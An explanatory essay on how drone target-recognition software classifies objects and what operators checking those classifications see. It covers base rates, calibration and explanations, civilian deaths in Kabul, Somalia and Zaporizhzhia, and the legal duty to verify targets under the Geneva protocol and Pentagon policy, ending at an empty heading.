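# Explaining a drone's target classifications to the people who must check them

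## What a drone reports when it reports a target

An unmanned aerial vehicle (UAV, or drone) carries a camera, an infrared sensor or a radar, and many drones also carry a small computer that runs recognition software on the sensor data. The sensor, computer and software make up the onboard perception system. A target classification is the software's assignment of an object to a class that its users treat as a target, such as truck, tank or person. The wider field, automatic target recognition (ATR), is nearly as old as radar. Early radar operators played the returning signal as sound and learned to tell bombers from fighters by ear. Today the software is usually a neural network trained on labelled images. In "aided" target recognition, the software finds and classifies objects, and a person makes the final identification.

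The US Army is developing aided target recognition for the small drones that its squads fly. Soldiers now watch a live video feed by eye for long stretches, over ground full of obstacles (Lafontaine, 2025, *C5ISR Center research connects aided target recognition with small UAS*). The Army's C5ISR Center, which researches sensors and communications, developed the new software with the defence research agency DARPA. During an exercise at Fort Irwin, California, a drone running the software flew to an area, searched it and sent back the objects it had detected, with no further human input. The detections go to a map application on an Android device that soldiers already carry.

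Rescue teams use the same kind of software to look for missing hikers. The engineers who build it use the same vocabulary, so the "target" is a person the team hopes to rescue.

### From the sensor to the screen

*Aerial Person Detection under Edge Constraints* (Venkat and Anjali, 2026), a study that the authors' own company funded, used 4K video that a drone shot straight down from 117 metres above a gravel trail. Each frame is 3,840 pixels wide, but the one person walking on the trail covers a few pixels, so the face and hands are lost before any software analyses the image.

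The frame then has to be small enough for the drone's computer to process. A detector is a model that draws boxes around objects in an image and gives each box a class and a score, and a detector light enough for a drone works on small images. When Venkat and Anjali shrank the whole frame to 640 pixels across and ran YOLO11n, a common lightweight detector, the walker was among its 16 highest-scoring boxes in 1.8% of the samples. The figure rose to 89.0% at 1,280 pixels and 91.7% with the frame cut into 24 full-resolution tiles, but those settings need four and 24 times the computation, and the processor draws on the flight battery. Tiling is also not always better. At 9.3 metres, the walker was among the top 16 boxes in 3.8% of samples with tiles and 69.2% with the shrunken frame. When no boxes appear on the screen, the operator cannot tell whether the trail is empty or the software searched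 the frame at the wrong size.

The detector chooses each class from a fixed list. If the list holds only truck, tank and person, the detector cannot report an ambulance; it will either box the vehicle as one of the three or leave it unboxed. Each box has a confidence score between 0 and 1, which is used to rank the boxes and is not necessarily the probability that the class is right. Engineers set a threshold, and the system discards every box that scores below it. It usually discards the runner-up class too, so a vehicle that scored 0.52 as a truck and 0.47 as a tank appears on the screen only as a truck.

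In video, a tracker links boxes from frame to frame. *Project SCOUT* (2026), a design for a drone that follows a fast-moving object, sets the detector's threshold at only 0.06. The tracker keeps boxes with scores this low if they fall where the object's earlier path predicts, because the flight controls need a steady signal. This suits steering but can mislead an operator, since a box that moves smoothly with a vehicle looks like constant reconfirmation of the class even when some frames contained almost no evidence for it. The evaluation in *MITE-Net* (2026), which presents a detector for search and rescue, is stricter. It counts a person as found only after matches in three frames out of five, each with a score above 0.5. Even so, frames taken a fraction of a second apart are nearly identical, so a rock that resembles a person in one will probably resemble a person in the next two.

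The radio link is often the tightest constraint. Venkat and Anjali had the drone send 16 small crops per frame, cut from a reduced copy of the image and totalling 154 kilobytes. On photographs from mountain search exercises, the full set of YOLO11n's boxes contained 81% of the people and the best 16 contained 71%. Nobody on the ground can recover the people who appear only in the other boxes, because the drone sends no picture of them. When a larger model on the ground re-scored the 16 crops, the share of people found was 53.7%, compared with 44.9% using the detector's own scores.

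Sending video also has drawbacks. In the system that *Beyond Visual Line of Sight* (2025) describes, the onboard computer ran at five frames a second, and compression artefacts occasionally altered the detector's confidence, particularly for distant objects. Compressing and transmitting an image took 0.8 seconds, in which a vehicle at 50 km/h travels about 11 metres.

The person checking the classification sees a labeled box, sometimes with the score beside it, or only a symbol on a map. Lafontaine describes detections reaching soldiers in the Army's system but doesn't mention a score or a reason accompanying them.

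### Class and status

Military usage distinguishes three levels of knowing what an object is. Detection means that something is there and merits a look. Recognition puts it in a class, such as truck rather than tank. Identification determines which type of truck it is, or which particular truck, and therefore often whose it is. (The terms are slightly confusing, because a "detector" performs both detection and recognition in a single pass.) Each level needs more detail than the one before, and the screen may label an object "truck" when the image has only enough pixels to show that something is there.

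None of the three levels settles whether the object is a lawful target. "Truck" names a class of object, but whether anyone may attack a particular truck depends on its use, its load, the people in and around it, and the legal tests that a later section sets out. Two trucks of the same make, one loaded with shells and the other with flour, can look identical from above. More pixels would improve recognition but would not settle whether attacking the truck is lawful.

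In search and rescue, a detector can also classify an object correctly without finding the target. Venkat and Anjali describe an earlier attempt by Thomas Manzini and Robin Murphy to help find a missing hiker, Patricia Wu-Murad, using a detector that had found 84.0% of the people in a standard test set. It produced no useful leads from 18,759 frames of the real search. It labelled bushes, rocks and branches as people and missed members of the search party. Even if it had correctly labelled the searchers as people, those detections would not have located Wu-Murad.

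### False alarms, misses and the base rate

A false alarm is a flag on something that is not a target, and a miss is a target that is not flagged. Lowering the threshold reduces misses but increases false alarms, so the right setting depends on the consequences of each error. *MITE-Net* treats false alarms as a secondary problem that drains the battery, because in a rescue the error that can kill is a miss. A false alarm can also kill when the flag may lead to a strike.

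How many flags are false depends heavily on how rare the targets are. Suppose a drone surveys 1,000 vehicles, of which 10 are military. The detector finds 95% of the military vehicles and wrongly flags 5% of the others. On average:

| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Military | 9.5 | 0.5 | 10 |
| Other | 49.5 | 940.5 | 990 |
| Total | 59 | 941 | 1,000 |

Of the 59 flagged vehicles, 9.5 are military, or about 16%. An operator who hears "95% accurate" and takes each flag as 95% likely to be right overestimates that likelihood by a factor of six. This happens even when the detector is working properly, because other vehicles outnumber military ones 99 to 1, and wrongly flagging 5% of them produces 49.5 false flags. For even half the flags to be correct, the share of other vehicles wrongly flagged would have to fall from 5% to just under 1%.

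The 5% false-alarm rate also changes with location. Venkat and Anjali set YOLO11n's threshold at one location to allow a fixed number of false alarms per frame, then tested it at locations it had not seen, where it produced 1.7 to 3.4 times that number. If the 5% in the example grew by the same factors, between 5% and 10% of flagged vehicles would be military. This is a rough estimate, because they counted false alarms per frame and the example counts them per vehicle. Detection rates can also fall on unfamiliar recordings. In a comparison that Venkat and Anjali label exploratory, their own small detector found 32.7% of people in infrared images when its training set included frames from the same recordings, and 12.3% when they kept those recordings out of training entirely.

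A detector is calibrated when its confidence matches its accuracy, so that 80% of the classifications it scores at 0.8 are correct. Calibration also holds only for a particular mix of objects. If engineers calibrated the detector where half the vehicles were military, a military vehicle is four times as likely as a non-military one to get a score of 0.8. In the district with 10 military vehicles in 1,000, the detector would still show 0.8 if each kind of vehicle looked the same as before, but the odds that the vehicle is military would be four to 99, a probability of about 4%.

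A second check can correct much of this if its errors are independent of the detector's. Suppose such a check has the same 95% and 5% rates. Applied to the 59 flagged vehicles, it would pass about nine military ones and 2.5 others, raising the military share from 16% to 78%. If the second check is a person looking at the same blurred crop, their errors will correlate with the detector's and the gain will be much smaller. From here on, verification means the operator's check of a classification against evidence, including evidence the classifier did not use.

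### Explanation and justification

An explanation describes what led the software to its classification, while a justification is evidence that the classification is correct and sufficient for the decision at hand. People use the words interchangeably in conversation, which does little harm unless someone has to act on the explanation or justification.

Suppose a detector learned the class "military truck" from images in which most military trucks stood on bare, rutted earth and most civilian ones on asphalt. It flags a truck on a dirt road with a score of 0.9. When an engineer paints out the truck and leaves the ground, the score for that box falls only to 0.85. She then restores the truck and replaces the ground with asphalt, and the score falls to 0.2. An explanation is faithful to the degree that it describes what the model actually used, so "the ground around the vehicle produced this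 score" is a faithful explanation. A saliency map, which is a heat map over the image, is one way to show it. The explanation also reveals that the detector classified the truck for a bad reason, since farm trucks stand on dirt roads too.

A second program might then write a caption for the same box: six wheels, canvas-covered cargo bed, drab green paint. Every item is visible in the image, and an experienced analyst might offer the same list. But the caption is false as an explanation of the detector's output, because the detector made almost no use of the truck. It may still be some evidence about this vehicle, though civilian hauliers also buy canvas-covered trucks. The harm comes with later flags, when the operator wrongly believes that the detector recognizes cargo beds.

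*User-intuitive Explanations for Increasing the Transparency of Autonomous Agents*, by Stramandinoli, Israelsen and colleagues at the arms manufacturer Raytheon, describes work on software that finds aircraft in satellite images. It defines an explanation as an accurate proxy for the decision maker that people can also understand. The prototype shows how hard it is to meet both requirements. It trains a second, more transparent model on the inputs and outputs of the first and explains the second, so an explanation could be faithful to the second model and wrong about the first. The researchers also want explanations to help operators verify that the target is the correct one. But an accurate proxy of a mistaken model reproduces the mistake, so a faithful explanation can give operators reasons for doubt and hints about where to look, but they have to confirm the target by other means. The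 workflow described in the paper allows for this, because the software highlights possible targets and analysts weigh whether the evidence supports or contradicts their hypothesis before they nominate one.

### The operator's three roles

How much checking a person can do depends on their role. An operator "in the loop" must approve each target before the system proceeds. An operator "on the loop" supervises a system that proceeds unless the operator stops it. An operator "out of the loop" only sets the mission (the area, the period and the classes to look for), and the software then selects the individual objects.

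Someone who approves each target needs time and evidence for each one, and can err by accepting bad advice (automation bias) or rejecting good advice (algorithm aversion). When a supervisor oversees the system, it proceeds unless they object, so they must notice a wrong classification to stop it, and any transmission delay leaves them less time to do so. Venkat and Anjali calculate that their best arrangement would yield about 77 false detections a minute at two frames a second, although one bush may account for many of them. A person who only sets the mission verifies no individual classifications. In that case, explanations can help the engineers who test the system beforehand and the investigators who look into mistakes afterwards.

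In the Army's system, the soldier approves decisions, at least those about using force. A squad leader who tried it told Lafontaine that it was especially useful "if you can choose which one to nominate and call for engagement." But the soldier sees only what the drone has sent, so he can reject a false alarm but can't catch a vehicle the software missed. A soldier watching the raw video, even a tired one, had some chance of spotting that vehicle.

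The system had not reached regular units when Lafontaine wrote in August 2025. ExecutiveGov's *Army C5ISR Center Tests Aided Target Recognition for Drones* reports a later trial with an operational unit and plans for a live flight test at Yuma Proving Ground in Arizona. Before that test, the C5ISR Center is pairing the software with a program that coordinates groups of drones, so one soldier could have to check detections from several aircraft. Neither account gives a false-alarm or miss rate.

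Approval also needs a working radio. Under a separate programme, the Army is sending small attack drones to every squad. In MeriTalk's *Army Moves to Equip Every Squad With Small Drones*, the officer in charge, Colonel Gregory Merkl, says adversaries are likely to try to jam the links such drones rely on. If the link drops while a drone is waiting for approval, the drone does what its designers chose in advance. It either holds off or attacks without approval, in which case the person who was supposed to approve each target has only set the mission.

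## Strikes that killed civilians in Kabul, Somalia and Zaporizhzhia

On 29 August 2021, an American drone strike on a car in Kabul killed an aid worker and nine members of his family. The radio links worked, and the team had about eight hours to check the car before firing. People watching drone video misidentified it. As far as anyone has disclosed, no recognition software picked it out. The case still bears on software because those people were doing the same job as an operator checking a target that software has marked on the screen, and they had far more time than most operators will get.

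### A white Corolla in Kabul

Three days earlier, a suicide bomber from the Afghan branch of Islamic State had killed 13 US service members and about 170 Afghans at a gate of Kabul airport, during the American evacuation. Intelligence reports warned of a second attack and mentioned a white Toyota Corolla, one of the most common cars in the city. Around 9 a.m. on the 29th, drone crews noticed a white Corolla near a house that analysts linked to Islamic State and followed it for the rest of the day.

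The driver was Zemari Ahmadi, who worked for Nutrition and Education International, a Californian aid group that owned the car. Matthieu Aikins and others retraced his day for The New York Times that September. Ahmadi picked up colleagues and his boss's laptop and reached the office at about 9:35 a.m. Later he drove some staff to a police station to ask the Taliban for permission to hand out food. By mid-afternoon he was back at the office, where a security camera recorded him filling plastic containers with water from a hose, because deliveries to his neighbourhood had stopped. He then drove colleagues home and turned into his own courtyard. At about 4:50 p.m. a Reaper drone fired one Hellfire missile, which killed Ahmadi, two other adults and seven children.

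| What the team saw | How they read it | What was happening, and what could have shown it |
|---|---|---|
| A white Corolla near a suspect house | The car in the threat reports | An aid worker was driving to work. The car's ownership would have pointed to the aid group. |
| A black bag | A possible bomb | It held a laptop. The boss who had asked for it could have said so. |
| Several stops across the city | A bomber's preparations | Ahmadi was giving colleagues lifts and running an office errand. The occupant of the building where he spent much of the day was an aid group. |
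| Men loading heavy containers | Explosives | They held water. The office camera had recorded him filling them. |
| One man meeting the car in a courtyard | A chance to strike with few bystanders | Children lived there. The drone's own video showed a child two minutes before launch. |
| A large fireball after impact | Proof of a bomb in the car | Military investigators later thought a gas tank had probably ignited. Experts who examined the scene for the Times found no sign of a second blast. |

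Lieutenant General Sami Said, the inspector general of the US Air Force, reported in November 2021 that he had found no violation of the law. He blamed errors in execution, poor communication and confirmation bias (the tendency to read new evidence as support for what one already believes). He stressed that the child was easy to miss for someone who wasn't looking for one.

The evidence was weak. Suppose the reports and the location had raised the chance that this was the bomber's car to one in 100, and that the bag, the stops and the containers were each three times as likely if the driver was a bomber as if he was not. The odds would then be 27 to 99, a probability of about 21%. Even that is probably too high, because the observations probably depended on one another. A man carrying a laptop bag looks dangerous mainly to people who already suspect his car.

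Anyone on the strike team could have asked "why this object?" at any point in those eight hours, and the answer would have been roughly what the middle column of the table lists. Checking who occupied the office would have added a different kind of evidence, but it might have been slow in a city the Taliban had just taken. Once the car was in a courtyard within a few kilometres of the airport, the team believed it had only minutes left. CNN reported in September 2021 that the CIA warned of civilians, possibly including children, seconds before the missile hit. One of Said's recommendations was to give someone in the strike cell the job of challenging the others' assumptions.

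Recognition software that worked perfectly would have labelled the car "car", which nobody disputed, and could not have distinguished water from explosives inside a closed container. It might have detected the child, if the child covered enough pixels.

The military was also slow to correct itself. General Mark Milley, then the most senior US officer, called the strike "righteous", and the Pentagon admitted the mistake only on 17 September, a week after the Times published. Documents the newspaper obtained in 2023 show that analysts had reported possible civilian casualties within minutes of the blast.

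### Somalia before and after Project Maven

By then the Pentagon had been using recognition software for almost four years. Its programme, Project Maven, uses AI to analyse drone video and other sensor data and find targets faster. Google withdrew from the project in 2018 after staff protests, and the data company Palantir took over. Palantir's Maven Smart System now shows the different feeds on one screen. The recognition models were first trained on thousands of hours of drone footage of Somalia, where US forces have fought the Islamist group al-Shabaab for years. In December 2017 the Pentagon introduced Maven at Baledogle, a Somali airbase where US special forces were stationed.

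Shabibi (2026), in *When the U.S. Military Implemented AI, Civilian Deaths Rose*, examined whether Maven had made strikes safer for civilians. The news site The Intercept published the investigation jointly with Airwars, an organisation that records civilian harm and titled its version *Maven's dawn*. The investigation compares Airwars' records for the two years before Maven reached Somalia with those for the two years after. Bot Mutiny's *Project Maven Somalia Civilian Deaths Rose, Airwars Data* (2026) gives the counts needed to calculate deaths per 100 strikes.

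| | Two years before | Two years after |
|---|---|---|
| Alleged US strikes | 64 | 153 |
| Civilians killed (minimum) | 25 | 79 |
| Civilians killed per 100 strikes | 39 | 52 |
| Strikes with reported civilian casualties | about 1 in 7 | more than 1 in 5 |

Deaths more than tripled while the number of strikes more than doubled. At the earlier rate of deaths per strike, 153 strikes would have killed about 60 people. The larger number of strikes therefore accounts for about 35 of the 54 additional deaths, and the higher toll per strike accounts for about 19.

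The higher toll may be partly due to chance. The proportion rose from one in seven of 64 strikes (about nine) to just over one in five of 153 (31). If the true risk had not changed and strikes were independent, a gap at least that wide would still occur more than a quarter of the time. The increase in the number of strikes is far too large to be explained by chance.

Several things besides Maven could have caused the rise. In March 2017, The Intercept (2020) reported, President Trump designated parts of Somalia "areas of active hostilities". Until then, US forces had needed near certainty that a strike would not harm civilians. The administration also moved approval further down the chain of command and used private contractors more. Shabibi's article itself names these causes. They are hard to separate from Maven because the new rules took effect about nine months before the software arrived,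 so the "before" period mixes about 15 months of strict rules with nine of loose ones. Splitting the records at March 2017 as well as December 2017 would better show how much of the rise began before Maven, though some of the other changes might still overlap with it.

Maven could have contributed to civilian deaths without misclassifying anything. A programme that finds more candidates faster lets commanders strike more often, and if the risk per strike stays the same, total deaths rise. Maven may also have lowered the risk per strike, with looser rules more than cancelling the gain. To find out, investigators would need to compare strikes that used the software with strikes that didn't, under the same rules and in the same area, but the Pentagon rarely discloses which strikes used it. The investigation's firmer conclusion is that nobody has produced evidence that Maven reduced harm.

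The counts themselves are uncertain. Airwars' *US Forces in Somalia*, an archived summary of the whole campaign since 2007, puts the minimum at 91 civilian deaths, counting only reports that Airwars graded as fair or that US forces confirmed. The two periods in the new comparison total 104. Either the new figures include weaker reports or Airwars has revised its records. Another organisation also gathered much of the data from before 2019, so a change in recording methods could look like a change in the war. Strikes are also hard to attribute because other countries carry them out in Somalia too. New America's *An Alleged Turkish Strike in Somalia Emphasizes the Challenge of Tracking Strikes* warns that a Somali government reference to "international partners" is weak evidence of American involvement.

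Official figures are much lower and have different problems. US forces have confirmed five civilian deaths in the entire campaign. According to a document obtained by The Intercept (2019), US Africa Command received 14 allegations of civilian casualties in Somalia in 2018 and judged two credible. The Intercept also found signs that the command may count every man of military age killed in a strike as a combatant. If it does, most misidentifications of men are never recorded as errors, and nobody can calculate how often a flag was false.

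Even the deaths that the command acknowledges are hard to explain. On 1 April 2018, four months after Maven arrived, a strike near El Buur killed a woman and her child. Africa Command at first denied civilian deaths and later admitted two. A Pentagon inquiry found that the team had followed standard procedures (Pulitzer Center, 2023). In 2025, U.S. Africa Command disclosed a new investigation after civil society groups supplied more information. There is no public information on whether Maven had any part in the strike.

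In reply to questions for the November article, Palantir said that Maven's technology is "critical" to protecting civilians in war. The reply quoted by Bot Mutiny includes no strike data, and the article carries no response from the Pentagon. Maven's early performance gives little reason for confidence. Katrina Manson, whose book *Project Maven* is the source for much of the programme's history, reports that the first models detected objects with under 30% accuracy in unfamiliar terrain, and at times under 10%. Those figures may not apply to Somalia, since the models had trained on Somali footage.

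The clearest individual case happened in October 2019 near the village of Barisha in Syria, where US special forces were raiding the compound of the Islamic State leader Abu Bakr al-Baghdadi. Most of their surveillance was directed at the compound. Maven detected a vehicle about 300 metres away that the human observers had missed, and the ground commander called in an attack. According to the survivor, a man named Barakat, the vehicle was carrying him and two other farm labourers home from an olive press. The other two died, and Barakat lost his right arm. The US military rejected his claim and never released the results of a second review.

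If Barakat's account is right, Maven still correctly classified the object as a vehicle. Somebody then had to judge whether the people in it were a threat. The ground commander was the person who could have asked why the software picked out this object, but an explanation from the software would have concerned the vehicle's appearance, which had no bearing on who was inside. Time was probably very short, since a car at 30 km/h covers 300 metres in 36 seconds. Software that finds objects people overlook is useful, but nobody will have been watching those objects beforehand. The commander at Barisha may have had almost no history on the vehicle, whereas the team in Kabul had eight hours of it, which they misread.

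For the Somali strikes, an intelligence analyst or a commander could have asked the same question. Outsiders can't tell how long they had or whether the system could give any answer. Later cases suggest the military's own records may be sparse. After air strikes in Iraq in February 2024, an official at US Central Command said publicly that Maven had helped to identify the targets. Airwars identified one of the dead as Abdul-Rahman al-Rawi, a 20-year-old student, and the Pentagon has admitted one civilian casualty. Yet according to The Independent's *‘We want to use it for everything’* (2026), Central Command later said it "did not know" about the use of AI in those strikes. If the command doesn't know whether AI classified a target, an investigator would struggle to find out the reason for the classification.

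### A petrol station in Zaporizhzhia

On 6 July 2026 a small Russian drone dived towards a petrol station in Zaporizhzhia, a Ukrainian city near the front line. It hit the wall of a neighbouring building and exploded, killing Tetiana Bubynets, a 19-year-old student, and two men, Oleksii Svirin and Roman Karpii. Seven weeks later The New York Times reported that the drone had been choosing its own target. Ukrainian officers, drone experts and forensic investigators had reached that conclusion after studying wreckage.

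Meduza's *NYT* (2026) lists the physical evidence. The drones, a type called Molniya, carried cameras but no antennas for communicating with an operator. The one that killed the three people was flying in a group of about six, none of which transmitted radio signals. The wreckage contained Nvidia Jetson Orin modules, small computers that cost a few hundred dollars and can run recognition software. The Insider's *Ukraine documents first civilian deaths caused by an experimental Russian AI-controlled drone* reports that Nvidia confirmed the make from photographs and said it doesn't sell the modules in Russia but cannot track resales.

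None of this proves that software chose the target. Rzeczpospolita's *Rosja testuje nową broń AI. Są pierwsze ofiary* points out that a drone without an antenna could be flying a programmed route. The stronger evidence is the module's contents, which the Russians had left unencrypted. Ukrainian experts say they found terrain images, which the drone could use to stay on course, and code that, by their reading, named the kinds of objects it should recognise and attack, including propane tanks.

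The link to this explosion is weaker. The investigators say they examined the wreckage of the drone that killed the three people, but the two drones that reporters saw and photographed were different ones that had failed to explode. Kateryna Bondar, an analyst at the Center for Strategic and International Studies in Washington, said that, if the findings are confirmed, this would be the first documented case of civilian deaths from a Russian drone of this kind. The Insider's report gives her statement without that condition.

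The reported sequence is inferred from this evidence. An operator programmed the drone to fly to the petrol station, and near the end the software looked for an object on its list, probably a propane tank, but failed to steer around the building. If so, the software may have classified the tank correctly, and three people died because the drone hit a wall. The software may instead have mistaken something else for a tank, or recognised nothing while the drone flew on towards its programmed destination. Vadym Kushnikov, a Ukrainian drone expert, describes the system as trained in virtual reality, and models trained on simulated images often perform worse on real ones. A log of the boxes and scores from the last few seconds might settle the question, but none is public.

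It would be premature to call the strike a misclassification. In the version that Ukrainian officials consider most likely, a saliency map might have highlighted the propane tank and shown that the software was working as designed. People had already chosen the city, the petrol station and the list of objects. A detector whose list contains only such objects also cannot report a student standing next to one.

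The drone had no radio link, so nobody could check its reasons for choosing a target after launch. Beforehand, the engineers who wrote the list and the operator who programmed the route could have asked "why this object?" with as much time as they wanted. The available answer was that a person had put propane tanks on the list. That doesn't settle whether attacking them was lawful, which a later section discusses. Investigators could ask the same question afterwards, and they recovered part of an answer because the module was unencrypted. If it had been encrypted, they would have known only that the drone had no antenna and used a common brand of computer.

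Older systems leave more room for a check because an operator picks the target, so at least one person has looked at it. Russia and Ukraine both already use machine vision widely to keep a drone on the target its operator picked. Ukraine says Russia has been testing drones that pick targets without an operator around Zaporizhzhia since May, and Ukraine is testing its own in occupied Crimea.

### What a false alarm costs and what a miss costs

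The Kabul team had just seen what a miss can do. The airport bombing killed about 183 people, and the strike on Ahmadi's car killed 10. Treat those as the costs of the two errors, and let *p* be the probability that a suspect car carries a bomb. Assuming that a strike on a real bomber harms no bystanders, striking loses fewer lives on average when

*p* × 183 > (1 − *p*) × 10,

which is true whenever *p* is above about 5%. Someone who applied this rule at its limit would destroy about 18 harmless cars, and kill about 180 people in them, for every bomb stopped.

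The calculation depends on assumptions that may be badly wrong, such as that every bomber who escapes the drone reaches the crowd. If checkpoints and closed gates stopped nine in ten, the expected deaths from a miss would fall to about 18 and the break-even probability would rise to 35%. The calculation also leaves out the option of watching for longer, and the law doesn't allow commanders simply to trade one group of deaths against another. A more careful rule might still not have saved Ahmadi, because a team convinced that the car held a bomb would have put *p* close to 1 and passed any threshold, whereas a better check would have changed their estimate.

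Misses were deadly in Somalia too. In October 2017, two months before Maven arrived, a truck bomb in Mogadishu killed more than 500 people, and officials blamed al-Shabaab. A commander who finds a truck bomb heading into a city has strong reasons to act on incomplete evidence. Those reasons are much weaker when a suspected fighter is sitting in a house or driving between villages, because a drone may be able to find the fighter again the next day. Averaging the harm from a miss across all 153 strikes would hide that difference. At Barisha the danger was more immediate, because fighters in an unnoticed vehicle could have reached the special forces within a minute.

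The balance between misses and false alarms was very different for whoever sent the drone to Zaporizhzhia. If its software had failed to recognise a propane tank, Russia would have lost a cheap drone, and no Russian soldier would have been in more danger because the tank survived. The harm from a false alarm fell on people at the petrol station. For the city's air defences, the drone was the target to find, and three people died because the defences missed it. Drones that transmit nothing are harder to find because receivers for control signals can't detect them.

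A false alarm can also lead to a miss, because drones following the wrong car cannot look for the right one. In Kabul, they followed Ahmadi for eight hours. The morning after the strike, Islamic State fired rockets at the airport from a launcher in the boot of a Toyota Corolla, near the house where Ahmadi had collected the laptop. That Corolla may or may not have been the car in the threat reports.

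## The legal duty to verify a target and what the operator must check

The main treaty on how to check a target is Additional Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions, which dates from 1977 and covers wars between states. Its rules concern what attackers must find out about a target before attacking, so they apply to a truck whether a neural network marked it or a lookout spotted it. The treaty contains no rules on recognition software.

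### Feasible checks and the treatment of doubt

Article 57 requires those who plan or decide on an attack to "do everything feasible to verify" that the target is a military objective. They must also choose weapons and methods that limit harm to civilians, and call off an attack if it becomes apparent that the target isn't military. Queguiner, who reviewed these precautions in the International Review of the Red Cross, notes that they are required only as far as they are feasible.

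An object is a military objective if it makes an effective contribution to military action and if destroying it offers a definite military advantage in the circumstances at the time. A truck can therefore become a lawful target when soldiers load it with shells and may stop being one after they unload it. According to the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), the only people an attacker may target directly are combatants, fighters, and civilians who are directly participating in hostilities.

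When the United Kingdom ratified the protocol, it declared that "feasible" means "practicable or practically possible" in the humanitarian and military circumstances at the time. Many other states read the word similarly. Waiting an hour to see who is using a truck is feasible if the truck is parked and endangers nobody, but may not be if it is heading for a checkpoint. In 2000, a committee reviewing NATO's bombing of Yugoslavia for the prosecutor of the UN war crimes tribunal wrote that commanders must direct their forces to use available technical means to identify targets. On that view, if the drone could have sent a picture, an army could not easily excuse a poor check by saying that its operator saw only a labelled box.

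The standard is slightly different for operations at sea or in the air. The *Tallinn Manual*, a handbook on the law of cyber warfare, explains that Article 57 requires "all reasonable" precautions in those operations, whereas "feasible" applies to air attacks on objectives on land.

If a check leaves doubt about whether a person is a civilian, Article 50 requires the attacker to treat that person as one. Article 52 has a similar rule for objects that normally serve civilian purposes, such as homes and schools. An attacker who doubts whether soldiers are using such an object for military action must presume that they aren't.

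Neither article specifies how much doubt is enough. A confidence score can't settle the question, because a box scored 0.9 may be wrong far more than one time in ten where real targets are rare. A wrong label can also remove the doubt that would have protected someone. A farm truck normally serves a civilian purpose, so in case of doubt Article 52 presumes that it isn't a military target. If the screen shows "military truck", an operator who trusts the label has no doubt, and the presumption never applies.

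### States outside the treaty

The United States, Iran and Pakistan signed the protocol but never ratified it, and India, Israel and Turkey never signed. Russia and Ukraine are both parties, so the protocol covers the strike in Zaporizhzhia. Even if the United States had joined, the protocol would not have governed the American strikes in Kabul and Somalia, because those were attacks on armed groups rather than another state's forces. But the ICRC regards the duty to verify as customary law, which binds all states in both kinds of war, and the United States accepts a general duty to take feasible precautions.

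States disagree more about doubt. Britain declared that the rule on persons applies only to substantial doubt that remains after a commander has assessed the available information, and that it doesn't override the duty to protect the commander's own troops. France made a similar declaration. The Pentagon's 2015 Law of War Manual denied that customary law contains any presumption of civilian status. A 2023 revision told commanders to presume that people and objects are protected unless the available information indicates that they are military objectives. This brought the American position closer to the treaty, but it leaves open how strong information such as a drone's label has to be to overcome the presumption.

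### What the Pentagon requires of the screen and the tests

Directive 3000.09, *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), sets the US Department of Defense's rules for weapons that use software to find or choose targets. The directive calls a weapon semi-autonomous if it engages only targets that an operator has selected, even if software found and ranked the candidates. An autonomous weapon can select and engage targets on its own once activated. Telling a weapon to attack any tank of a certain model doesn't count as selecting a target, because the directive treats a tank model as a class of targets. If Ukrainian investigators are right about the Zaporizhzhia drone, it was autonomous by this definition.

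Weapons of both kinds must allow "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force", a phrase that doesn't require a person to approve each target. The directive then sets three requirements for what operators see and use:

- Trained operators must readily understand the interface, for example because it clearly indicates which actions they need to perform and which the system will perform.
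- It must give transparent feedback on the system's status.
- It must provide clear procedures for switching functions on and off.

A screen with a labelled box, a status light and an obvious off switch might meet all three. The list doesn't include the confidence score, the runner-up class, the image the label was based on or any reason for the label.

A separate paragraph of the directive comes closest to requiring explanations. It calls for technologies and data sources that are "transparent to, auditable by, and explainable by relevant personnel." Under this wording, the personnel give the explanations, and they could be engineers who explain, months before anyone flies the detector, how they trained it. The requirement is also limited to what is "appropriate" given the possible consequences of a mistake. The paragraph probably doesn't give an operator the right to a reason for each box.

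The testing requirements are more demanding. Developers must test a weapon in realistic conditions, against opponents who adapt to it, and retest it after changing the software. The service that owns the weapon must watch for changes in the weapon's surroundings that call for further tests. The directive sets no maximum error rate, but it makes a senior official responsible for overseeing work on minimum reliability standards.

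The directive leaves a large gap because it excludes unarmed drones and systems that are not weapons. It may not cover, for example, a surveillance drone that marks a truck for a soldier who then calls in artillery. *Defining Autonomy*, from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), argues that the Pentagon should treat the software that combines sensor data and selects targets as a separate weapon system. The software's target labels would then fall under the same rules as the missile.

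Practice also falls short of policy in places. In October 2026 the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal programmes for Congress, published a survey of officials on 10 of the Pentagon's more than 300 AI projects. Some of the 10 identify targets. KJZZ's *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows* (2026) reports that three officials did not know whether anyone would continuously monitor their project after deployment, and four said their project's requirements weren't aligned with the Pentagon's principles for responsible AI. The sample is small, some of the projects were at an early stage, and the principles come from a memo rather than a binding instruction.

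On 5 June 2026 President Trump ordered an update to the directive within 90 days and a review every year after that (White House, *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11*, 2026). A week later Senator Ruben Gallego (2026) wrote to the defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, worried that a rapid revision could shorten testing or limit the ability of commanders and operators to exercise judgment. Just Security's *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul* expresses less concern about the update and presents it as a chance to tighten definitions that people routinely confuse. The deadline was 3 September, but the Pentagon does not appear to have published a new version, so the 2023 text remains the best public guide to its rules.

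### The Geneva text of September 2026

Two days after that deadline, the 128 states party to the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons agreed on a nonbinding text about autonomous weapons. The convention bans or restricts weapons that states consider indiscriminate or needlessly injurious. According to Reuters' *States reach agreement at autonomous weapons talks in Geneva*, the United States and Russia prefer national guidelines to binding international rules, and the United States sought flexibility in the text, including on the exercise of human judgment.

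The final night's changes upset campaigners. Nicole van Rooijen, executive director of Stop Killer Robots, told Reuters that three years of work had been "substantially diluted in the last hours." Her group thought the negotiators had weakened the definition of an autonomous weapon and the measures to protect civilians. Watson's *Uno erzielt Fortschritt bei Einschränkung von «Killer-Robotern»* (2026) reported that the states did not publish the document when they adopted it, so outsiders could not compare the wording with earlier drafts. Watson also quoted van Rooijen as saying that the text affirms the need for substantial human control.

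An operator can exercise "judgment" just by setting the mission, but "control" suggests that someone can still step in after launch.

In November, states agreed to spend two years developing an international pact. Some delegations objected to the word "negotiate", so the mandate uses "develop" and leaves open whether the pact will be binding (Yeni Safak, *Countries agree at UN talks to develop international 'killer robots' pact*).

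### Whether the law requires an explanation

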